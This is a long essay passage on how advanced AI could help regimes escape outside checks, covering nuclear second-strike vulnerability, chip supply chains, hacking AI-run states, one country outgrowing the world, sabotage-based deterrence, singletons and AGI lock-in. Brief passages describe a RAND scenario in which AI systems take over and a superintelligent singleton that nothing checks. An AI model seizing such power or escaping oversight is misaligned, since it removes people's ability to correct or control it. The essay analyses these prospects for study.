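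### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

The same technology might take away the protection that nuclear weapons give. Lalwani names three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint readings from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined these and other technologies and found that only one improves detection, the use of AI to process passive sonar data. He considers the improvement gradual and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the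 coming decades.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that better sensors will probably help missile submarines more than the forces hunting them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, in waters they can fill with sensors and mines and patrol with ships and aircraft. An American force would have to search those waters while under attack. He expects such submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

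Missiles on lorries are more exposed. An attacker already has more satellite pictures than its analysts can study, and AI could go through them quickly, shrinking the area the attacker had to bombard. The missiles' owner can respond with decoys, nets over the roads and faster lorries. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so a regime could fall well behind in technology and still hide its missiles.

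Command systems are the least certain case. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. AI-assisted hacking could perhaps delay orders or blind early-warning radars, but the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Killing the leaders or cutting off their communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

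An attacker has to succeed against every target at once, which is its basic difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 60 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of them. If the chances are independent, it has only a 55% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each target. In practice the chances would be linked, which could help the attacker if one flaw in a command network kept every launcher from firing, or the defender if one good type of decoy saved dozens of them.

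Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable harm, so an attacker would gain little by destroying the rest. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A small arsenal is less reassuring to a regime whose rivals hold this second view.

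Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, challenges this confidence by arguing that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI might build satellites that watch every ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he thinks could cut the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands. That might make leaders more willing to order one.

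His argument depends on the relative cost of attack and defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so missile defence isn't worth the money. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence would be far cheaper than attack.

That is a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one. At the illustrative prices in his example, a tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and a much richer attacker could still win an arms race by adding missiles. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic on the figures he gives. Research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI did all of this work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and from office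 work within manufacturing, which is possible but harder to predict.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improves faster than a threatened state can adapt, the state may be vulnerable for a time. Something similar happened between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to find them all. A sudden improvement in the analysis of existing satellite data would be especially dangerous because the other side might not notice it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that strategic weapons generally take a very long time to modify. There is little evidence yet about how fast AI will improve or how fast states will adapt, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls that evidence "nascent" at best.

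If AI does expose nuclear forces, small arsenals will probably be vulnerable first. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's. A dictatorship with a large arsenal is therefore likely to keep its protection longer than one with a small arsenal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes AI-based weapons that let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence from a "strategic monopoly" that ends deterrence. Only a strategic monopoly would clearly let outsiders remove a well-armed nuclear regime by force.

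A regime that feared an attack on its arsenal might let machines decide whether to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the optimists' argument that such a system makes it pointless to kill a country's leaders first. But the system could respond to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a mistake, and an automatic system might have treated it as real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also worry that AI involvement in military decisions could make major wars more likely. Automating retaliation could therefore make a regime safer from invasion while putting everyone, including its own people, at greater risk.

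### What an AI-run economy needs from abroad

A regime that can deter invasion may still depend on foreign factories for the specialised chips that run advanced AI. Making the best of these chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Each one has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and ASML took about two decades to develop the technology.

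China has never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them, and the Netherlands and Japan later added their own restrictions. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produced fairly advanced phone chips in 2023 with older machines, though at higher cost and apparently with more waste. By the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. China also lags in making the fast memory that AI chips need, most of which comes from South Korea.

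The United States is not self-sufficient in AI chips either. American firms design the leading ones, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, largely in Taiwan. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began mass production at the end of 2024, using an older process than the company's most advanced one. Chip manufacturing also depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands and many chemicals from Japan.

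Minerals give China leverage of its own. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. Other countries have deposits, but mines and refineries take years to open.

China and the United States could probably both power an AI-run economy from domestic sources if they had to. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, much of it from its own coal, but imports roughly 70% of its oil. The United States exports more energy than it imports but has struggled to connect new data centres to the grid quickly enough.

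Data and people are easier to secure than chips. A state can copy most of the data it needs before anyone cuts off access. China trains large numbers of engineers and has restricted the travel of its best AI specialists, while the United States relies heavily on foreign-born researchers, many of them from China.

Neither China nor the United States could have closed its main supply gaps during 2026. A leading chip factory takes several years to build and equip, so China still has to use foreign or inferior chipmaking machines, and the United States still needs Taiwanese factories and Chinese refineries. Other autocracies are much further from supplying themselves. Russia, for example, has plenty of gas and minerals but no modern chip industry.

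American export controls have slowed China and raised its costs, but they have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought American products. Smugglers have brought banned chips into the country. The US government has also been inconsistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then reversed that decision three months later. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

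An embargo would probably do more to weaken a regime against its rivals than to loosen its control at home. Suppose a regime owns a million AI chips, needs 250,000 of them to run its police and administration, and loses a tenth of its remaining chips to breakdowns each year. It could keep those services running for about thirteen years without any new chips. If a rival started with the same number and doubled its computing power every year, it would have more than fifty times as much as the regime after five years. The regime might therefore fall far behind long before it ran short of chips for watching its own people, and it might never run short if it could make even mediocre ones.

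AI could also help a country fill gaps in its supply chain by designing substitutes for foreign machines and working out how to build them. The country would still need factories, pure materials and time to experiment. China might manage this within a couple of decades even without much help from AI. A country the size of Cuba or Eritrea could hardly reproduce the whole supply chain, however capable its AI was.

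### Keeping up without foreign ideas

North Korea is an example of the harm isolation can do. In the early 1960s it was at least as industrialised as South Korea. By 2024 its income per person was about a thirtieth of the South's, according to South Korea's central bank. A famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps many more.

Isolation was only one of the reasons North Korea fell behind South Korea. The North also kept central planning, spent heavily on its army, lost Soviet aid and later faced severe sanctions. But the South had grown largely by importing machines, copying foreign methods and selling to foreign customers who rejected bad products, and a country that closes itself off loses all three.

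The regime nevertheless survived. It put its limited resources into missiles and nuclear weapons, and its rulers could live comfortably in a poor country. NDTV's *Why US Strikes On Iran Will Harden North Korea's Nuclear Resolve* argues that closer ties with Russia and China have also made sanctions less effective. A regime can apparently fall far behind without losing power, as long as it keeps up in the few areas its survival depends on.

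Isolation also has advantages for rulers. GZERO Media reports that North Korea's state media kept Khamenei's death from the public in 2026, presumably because it might have made Kim look vulnerable. Until now, a regime that kept out dangerous foreign ideas, such as the knowledge that other dictators have fallen, has usually also lost many useful ones, such as new crop varieties and better machine tools.

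AI could let a regime import foreign technical knowledge without foreign political ideas. Models trained on the world's scientific literature already contain much foreign knowledge, and officials could let engineers ask them about metallurgy while blocking questions about politics. If AI systems also became good researchers, they could make new discoveries without the regime having to host foreign professors or send students abroad, who might return with opinions it considers dangerous. An AI adviser also wouldn't have lived abroad, as Gorbachev's adviser Yakovlev had in Canada.

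Whether AI researchers would let a closed state keep up with other countries depends partly on its size. Suppose it does a tenth of the world's research and the other countries share their results with one another. Without access to their work, it would be competing with nine times its own effort. But a closed state can usually read foreign journals and steal what other countries keep secret. It would fall far behind only if those countries stopped publishing or if it lacked the equipment to use what it learned. China could perhaps do enough research itself to stay competitive for a long time, but a small dictatorship would still depend on foreign discoveries, even with excellent AI researchers.

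AI planners also face a problem that the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945, which is that no central office could gather the scattered knowledge that market prices bring together. Machines could send data directly from every factory and mine, and AI could process far more of it than any ministry could. But much of the information in prices is about what customers want, which data from factories and mines would not show. Lacking that information would matter less to a ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work.

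Nobody has tried to run a whole economy this way. Even with better calculation, a ruler can direct an efficient economy towards a foolish goal, and without foreign countries to compare results with, he might take much longer to notice the mistake.

### Reaching a closed state through its computers

The regimes that AI helps most may also become the easiest to hack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that AI systems were rapidly getting better at carrying out long hacking tasks by themselves. Pimpale thinks attackers could use similar skills to confuse or delay a state's early warning systems. Success on a test network is weak evidence that AI could hack a military one, whose owners watch it constantly and may have disconnected it from the internet. But disconnected systems can still be attacked. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged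 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no direct internet connection.

North Korea has relatively few targets for cyberattack, because few of its people use the internet and much of its economy runs without computers. An AI-run state would be much more exposed. A foreign government could never have bribed every soldier in Stalin's army, but it might be able to disable every police drone on the same day by exploiting a flaw in the software they share. Automation would then create an outside check that older dictatorships did not face.

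A regime could reduce the risk of being hacked by using several kinds of software, keeping some systems offline and using AI to find flaws before its enemies do. Winter-Levy thinks it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers need only one way in, but defenders can examine and repair their own code, and a rich state could spend enormous sums on this. A poorer regime that rented its systems from abroad would have fewer of these options.

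A successful attack might not free anyone. If foreign hackers disabled the machines that guard the palace and control the streets, the population would have a chance to act, but perhaps only for a few hours, and people without organisations or leaders might be unable to use that chance. The hackers might instead take control of the machines themselves, which would replace one set of rulers with another. And if the regime had nuclear weapons, it might mistake an attack on its police network for the start of an attempt to disarm it. Foreign governments would therefore have good reason not to attack, even if they knew how to break into the machines.

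Hacking can also support closed states. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Better AI tools could help the regime steal more foreign money and technology without opening the country to outsiders.

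## Whether one state could overtake all the others

A regime with a secure nuclear arsenal and its own chip factories would be hard for its neighbours to remove, but other states would still be outside its control. A state that led in advanced AI might become so strong that the rest of the world together could not resist it. Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to achieve complete world domination. A government with such an advantage might choose not to use it.

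A state could gain such a lead militarily, by developing weapons that disable its rivals' forces, or economically, by growing until everyone else's output was tiny by comparison. Economic growth doesn't break any treaty, and rivals might find no particular moment to object.

Growth alone might not be enough, though, because nuclear weapons can protect even a much poorer state. When Winter-Levy made this point to Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about the economic route, Davidson agreed that he had overlooked it but said that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disarm a nuclear state eventually. The economic route may therefore still end with a military step.

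### How a lead could widen

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson notes that countries' output has doubled roughly every thirty years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. With AGI, a country could spend its output on AI systems and robots that act as extra workers, and they would produce more output to spend on more of them. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so the larger country would pull away. Davidson says that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and he is tentative about his own conclusions.

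An example with numbers invented here shows the effect. Suppose a country's output *Y* grows according to d*Y*/d*t* = *Y*², so that its growth rate at any moment equals *Y*. A country that starts with output *Y*₀ then produces *Y*₀ / (1 − *Y*₀*t*) at time *t*. Country A starts at 2 and country B at 1, and neither learns from the other.

| Time | Output of A | Output of B | A as a multiple of B |
|---|---|---|---|
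| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

Under equal exponential growth, the last column would stay at 2.

The same equation makes A's output infinite at time 0.5, which cannot happen. Shortages of energy, land or raw materials would slow A down at some point, and B could then catch up. If output cannot exceed 10 in either economy, A reaches that limit at time 0.4 and B at time 0.9. A would then lose its lead, unless it had used the time in between to make the lead permanent.

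One way a state could overtake all the others is by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that produced 90% of the world's output took 90% of the solar system's energy, it would keep its share even after growth stopped and others had matched its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with only 60% of world output could take nearly everything, since the others would have good reason to stop it. The idea assumes that industry in space becomes practical before the country loses its lead.

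### Why the leader would need more than half

Countries that trade with one another grow together, which makes it harder for one country to overtake the rest. Suppose the United States produces 1 and the rest of the world 3, roughly the proportions today, and the other countries trade so freely with one another that they act as one economy. If both grow as in the example above, the United States would reach 1.43 by time 0.3 and the others 30. The American share would fall from 25% to less than 5%. A country that cuts itself off gains from this kind of growth only if it already produces more than the rest of the world combined.

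Davidson thinks the United States could pass that mark by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is loose, because Britain started from a very small share and never came close to outproducing the rest of the world. Even in the late nineteenth century, it produced only about a tenth of world output. A group of countries would need a smaller increase, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

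No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world market would be expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third, in which case a country that produced most of the world's output would still do so. But the other countries could go on trading with one another and might lose much less. If the leading country's output fell from 60 units to 20 while the others' combined output stayed at 40, it would fall behind. Davidson considers a gradual withdrawal more plausible. He adds that a leading country that could credibly threaten to withdraw might not have to, because it could demand terms of trade that kept it ahead.

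### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy it, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. The same happens in AI. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Davidson thinks a single graph in the announcement made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later.

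The leading country's own companies would help the countries behind it. AI systems can supply thinking, but most of the world's factories and skilled workers are outside the United States. An American company might earn the most by having its AI teach German workers to build robots with German machines, and the robots would then be in Germany.

Governments have tried to prevent this kind of spread before. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted the export of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island.

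Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI would shut off this route. If AI systems did the research, hardly any human would know the secrets, so nobody could carry them abroad as Slater did. A spy could not get a job among AI systems in a data centre, and Kokotajlo thinks those systems would be much easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people. States behind in AI would also find it harder to hack the leader. Engineers abroad could still buy a new machine and dismantle it, but they would work at human speed while the leader's technology kept advancing.

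The same head start puts the leader further ahead when growth is faster. Suppose the followers always reach the leader's level of output one year later. If output doubles every thirty years, the leader is only about 2% ahead. If it doubles every year, the leader's output is twice as large as the followers', and if it doubles every month, about 4,000 times as large.

Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but he thinks technology spreads mostly because companies sell products and publish results. He also doubts that the delay would stay the same, because the followers could use their own AI systems to copy. If the delay and the doubling time both shrank to a month, the leader would again be only twice as large. Kokotajlo replies that the followers' AI would be too far behind to do this, because when research runs a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals fifty years of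 ordinary progress.

Davidson concedes that copying might be too slow while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. But he expects that rapid improvement to end, and other countries to have AI of nearly the same quality soon afterward. If the new factories took many more years to build, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the factory building to overlap with the rapid improvement in AI, so the leader would already own most of the useful factories and machines by the time other countries had similar AI.

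The outcome therefore depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson calculates how fast a single company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world, starting with $1 trillion of equipment against about $400 trillion elsewhere. If its rivals caught up in AI after nine months, the company's equipment would have to double every month to overtake theirs by then. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what he expects just after AGI, it would need almost nine years even if everyone else's equipment stopped growing. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did, because the company could first use its AI to improve the AI. Nobody has evidence about either rate, since no factory can yet reproduce itself.

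### How large the lead has been

Public comparisons of AI models have shown fairly small gaps. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from a website where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. In January 2024 the best American model's rating was about 9% higher than the best Chinese model's, and by February 2025 the lead had shrunk to under 2%. Over the same period, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, whose files anyone may download, narrowed from about 8% to under 2%. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 12% to 5% within about a year.

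These figures date from early 2025, and one new release can change them. Votes on chatbot answers also reveal little about which systems are best at research, or about models that companies keep for their own use. Computing power is less evenly spread than the ratings suggest, because American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips.

A lead of a few months has so far been commercially useful but of little strategic importance. If research moved at a hundred times its normal pace, the four months between o1 and DeepSeek's model would equal about 33 years of research at the normal pace. Whether the leader is four months ahead or one will therefore matter a great deal if research accelerates.

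### Who would hoard a lead

To outgrow the world, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their most valuable products abroad. This would make its people poorer for a time, and its companies might lose foreign customers to a competitor. Davidson doubts that the United States, as now governed, would do this. American companies compete with each other, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies to dominate them.

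He thinks a small group that seized power in a coup might do it, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block any sale that helped foreigners. A ruler whose people cannot remove him can make them bear the losses from hoarding, so the regimes that most need outside limits may also be the best able to escape those limits.

Alternatively, the United States and its allies might try to outgrow the autocracies by extending the existing controls on AI chips, or a Chinese-led group might try to outgrow the democracies. Members of either group would have reason to fear that their own partners would later leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal countries can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the group together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop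 part of the economy from breaking away.

Governments would also need to turn AI into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically gain dominance by building AGI first. The systems would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. The report also advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

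*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight scenarios that vary by how many actors build AGI and who gains from it. In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI because the technology helps attackers more than defenders. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. This scenario requires the United States to depend much less on foreign suppliers than it does today. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads by putting AI to work faster and selling surveillance systems abroad, while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest.

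In both scenarios one state is well ahead of the others, but it does not have a decisive strategic advantage. In the actual 1990s, the United States could not dictate to Russia or China. In three of the other scenarios no state leads for long: the United States and China stay level, AGI becomes so cheap that states lose control of it, or the AI systems themselves take over. Pavel and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. They chose them for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts.

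They treat the cost of building AGI as one of the main influences on what kind of world results. If AGI requires enormous data centres, only a few states and companies can build it, and export controls can keep others out. If someone finds a cheaper method or steals a finished model, many more can have it. A leader therefore has to worry about theft as well as research, because a model's files are far easier to copy than a factory.

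### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might attack before the leader's advantage became overwhelming. In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, China sees the United States pulling ahead and takes radical action, perhaps to gain control of Taiwan and its chip factories. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, when American sanctions threatened to cripple its economy. They point out that a government might start such a war because of its beliefs about AGI, even if they were wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought being first to develop AGI would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

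In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to turn this danger into a deterrent. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance would endanger everyone if it lost control of a very capable system, and could threaten the survival of other states if it kept control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling the AI's training and, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think the world is already close to it.

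*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for such sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These cases are weak evidence for a stable system of deterrence, because none of the three targets could sabotage its attackers' programmes in return, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

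The threat works only if each state knows how far its rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a new system. A state that misses a rival's breakthrough will not react in time, and a state may also attack because it wrongly believes a rival has made one.

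Covert sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI could make the leading projects so well monitored and so resistant to hacking that only a missile strike would stop them. An example with invented numbers shows why this would be dangerous. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and would lose all of that if a rival's AI project succeeded. Sabotage would stop the project 70% of the time, but carries a 20% chance of a war in which the government would lose 80. The expected loss from war is 16, so sabotage is worthwhile if the project's chance of success is above about 23%. If the only option were a missile strike that was just as likely to work but carried an 80% chance of war, the expected loss would be 64 and the threshold about 91%. The government would then tolerate all but the most threatening projects, and striking those would probably start a war.

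Critics also object to the threat itself, which Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND called "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state bidding for total dominance is the one that upsets the balance. That reply is persuasive for an open bid for dominance but less so for an ordinary commercial project, which may look much the same from abroad until it is nearly finished.

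Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favors mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, whoever is ahead. A state can build resilience without judging how close a rival is to AGI, which is hard to observe. But resilience would fail if the leader's advantage became decisive, and by then it would be too late for sabotage.

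### What happened in earlier state systems

According to balance-of-power theory, states that fear a rising power build up their own strength and ally against it. This gives some reason to expect that they would stop a leading state before it could dominate them. Modern European history seems to support the theory, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, studied systems of states outside modern Europe, including those of the ancient Middle East, Greece, India and China. They found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems kept several independent powers for centuries, but in others one state came to dominate the rest. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books, similarly concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of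 the theory but might be consistent with a weaker one.

China before 221 BC is the clearest example of a balance of power that failed, and is the subject of the chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007). Seven large states had fought one another for more than two centuries. The state of Qin reorganised its army, taxes and farming more thoroughly than the others did. Its rivals formed alliances against it, but each was tempted to let its neighbours do the fighting, and Qin broke the alliances up with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the other six states one after another. The Qin dynasty fell to rebellions within about fifteen years. Eliminating every major foreign rival did not save it from its own people, though automated armies and police might have.

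Wohlforth and his co-authors suggest two reasons why domination did not happen more often. Conquerors often could not govern what they had taken, and new states from outside the system sometimes joined it and restored the balance, much as Russia and later the United States did in Europe. AI would weaken the first limit if it let a conqueror run distant provinces without relying on officials who might rebel. The second limit is already gone, because the present system covers the whole world and there are no outside states left to join it.

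The ancient cases are a poor guide in other ways, since none of those states had nuclear weapons and few could have doubled their output in a lifetime. A more recent case suggests that a leading state may also hold back. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it produced nearly half of the world's manufactured goods. It did not try to subdue the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949 with help from spies in the American programme. The United States had few bombs in the first years, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American voters also wanted their soldiers home, a restraint that an entrenched regime with automated forces would not face.

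## Singletons and world government

A state that overtook all the others could annex them, give them orders or leave them alone, and only some of these choices would make it a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires the agency at the top of the world order to be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A state can be the strongest without meeting these conditions, and in 1946 the United States met neither for the world as a whole.

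The word "internal" makes this definition demanding. A world government that could not put down a revolt would not be a singleton, even though it had no foreign rivals, because its people could still remove it. People under a singleton can change it only by means it permits, such as elections, and it is also entrenched if it permits none.

### What each kind would leave outside

A world state would put every country under one political authority, leaving no foreign countries. Its provinces might still differ from one another as much as countries do now. If the state were too weak to stop a province from seceding, one successful rebellion would create a foreign country again.

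Other countries would still exist alongside a dominant state. Their people might live better than its own, and its subjects might hear about this or flee there. Foreign example and emigration could therefore still limit the regime when invasion and competition no longer did, but only as long as the regime tolerated them. If it felt threatened by a neighbour's freedom, it could order the neighbour to end that freedom.

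The agency at the top could also be an AI. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security. Countries might keep their own governments under it. The machine would be an external check on those governments because it could depose any of them, but nothing would check the machine itself. A world state would likewise check national governments while facing no external check of its own. The regimes that outsiders have removed had mostly attacked their neighbours, whereas a world authority could have stopped the Khmer Rouge in 1975 without waiting for them to attack Vietnam.

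A binding agreement with enforcement usually leaves much more uncovered, and the states that sign it remain independent rivals in those areas. Bostrom allows that a moral code could amount to a singleton if people everywhere enforced it on one another and it coordinated the behaviour of the whole world. Ordinary treaties coordinate far less than that. Members of the European Union accept common rules on trade and much else, but *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) points out that the EU could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq.

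Even when governments stay independent, an agreement between them can reduce the competition that helps check entrenched regimes. About 140 governments have endorsed a 15% minimum tax on multinational firms. Ilya Somin objects in his Cato Institute essay that the tax would suppress useful competition between governments.

### Why critics fear a world government

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains why Immanuel Kant, who wanted a plan for perpetual peace, did not propose a world state. When there are several states, foreigners can remove a tyranny, and its own people can overthrow it or at least flee. Under a world government, refugees would have nowhere to go, and rebels would have nowhere to hide and no supporters abroad. Kant preferred a confederation of sovereign states that traded with one another.

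His point about rebels implies that internal checks would also be weaker in a world without foreign states. Many civil wars have ended because one side gained or lost foreign help. Under a world government, neither rebels nor the regime could get such help, but the regime would hardly need it.

Kant wrote in 1795 that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. He feared oppression followed by chaos, which is different from the modern fear of a tyranny that never ends.

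Bryan Caplan's argument concerns future leaders more than rebels. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or only by luck. He thinks such regimes have to expose their future leaders to freer countries, which suggests that their neighbours were a large part of the reason they didn't last. If there were no other countries, a totalitarian state could not fall behind anyone, and foreign prosperity could not demoralize its future leaders.

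In 2008 Caplan quoted on Econlib his own estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The estimate is unconditional, so it allows for the chance that no world government forms. If a world government had, say, a one in four chance of forming, and nearly all the danger came through one, his figure would imply about a 20% chance that a world government would end in lasting totalitarianism. Caplan admitted he was guessing, and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect of such a government.

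80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* puts the risk below 1% over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The other estimate, 5% over ten centuries, is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly, so the two are closer than they look. But 80,000 Hours also counts regimes that dominate only a substantial part of the world. Nobody has data that could show whether either figure is right.

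Somin worries that a world government that begins as a democracy could become a dictatorship. In his example, the chance of this is 1% each year, which makes the risk over a century 63%. He gives the risk as 37%, but that is the chance that the government stays democratic.

A democracy in a world of many states might face the same yearly risk, but it could recover with help or inspiration from abroad. If fallen democracies had a 2% chance of recovering each year, about a third of such countries would be dictatorships at any given time in the long run. A world government that could not recover would have an 87% chance of being a dictatorship after two centuries, and that chance would keep rising. In practice, the yearly risk might fall as democratic habits took hold. Somin thinks the chance of totalitarianism, the worst case, would be well below 50% in the first century or two.

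In *Beware Competent World Govt*, the economist Robin Hanson recalls his long-standing worry that even without a tyrant, a world government might rot, destroy civilization or forbid people to settle space. He used to find some comfort in the incompetence of existing governments. They seem to work worse at larger scales, people would resist them, and a world government built on their model probably wouldn't last.

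Hanson now worries about a competent world government, partly because of futarchy, a system he invented in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If a world futarchy had the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents, he thinks it might prevent rivals from arising and keep its residents content while the culture drifted and the population slowly shrank to nothing.

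*Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that weak government may be a large part of why societies have competed so much, and that this competition helped them adapt. With stronger government, societies that chose bad goals would decline faster and others would flourish. It predicts that this variety would be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But if a single world government chose bad goals, there would be no healthier society to replace it.

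### A lasting institution run by AGI

Critics of world government have usually had to assume that a global regime could hold together. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman try to show how it could. They start with an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, and ask whether AGI would let it pursue the same goals for millions of years.

A world government trying to preserve its founders' goals would first have to record them. A constitution contains a few thousand words, and later generations argue about what its founders would have thought of cases the founders never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store whole minds that understood their aims in detail and could judge new cases. Error-correcting codes would repair small faults in the data, and keeping copies in many places would let the record survive any local disaster.

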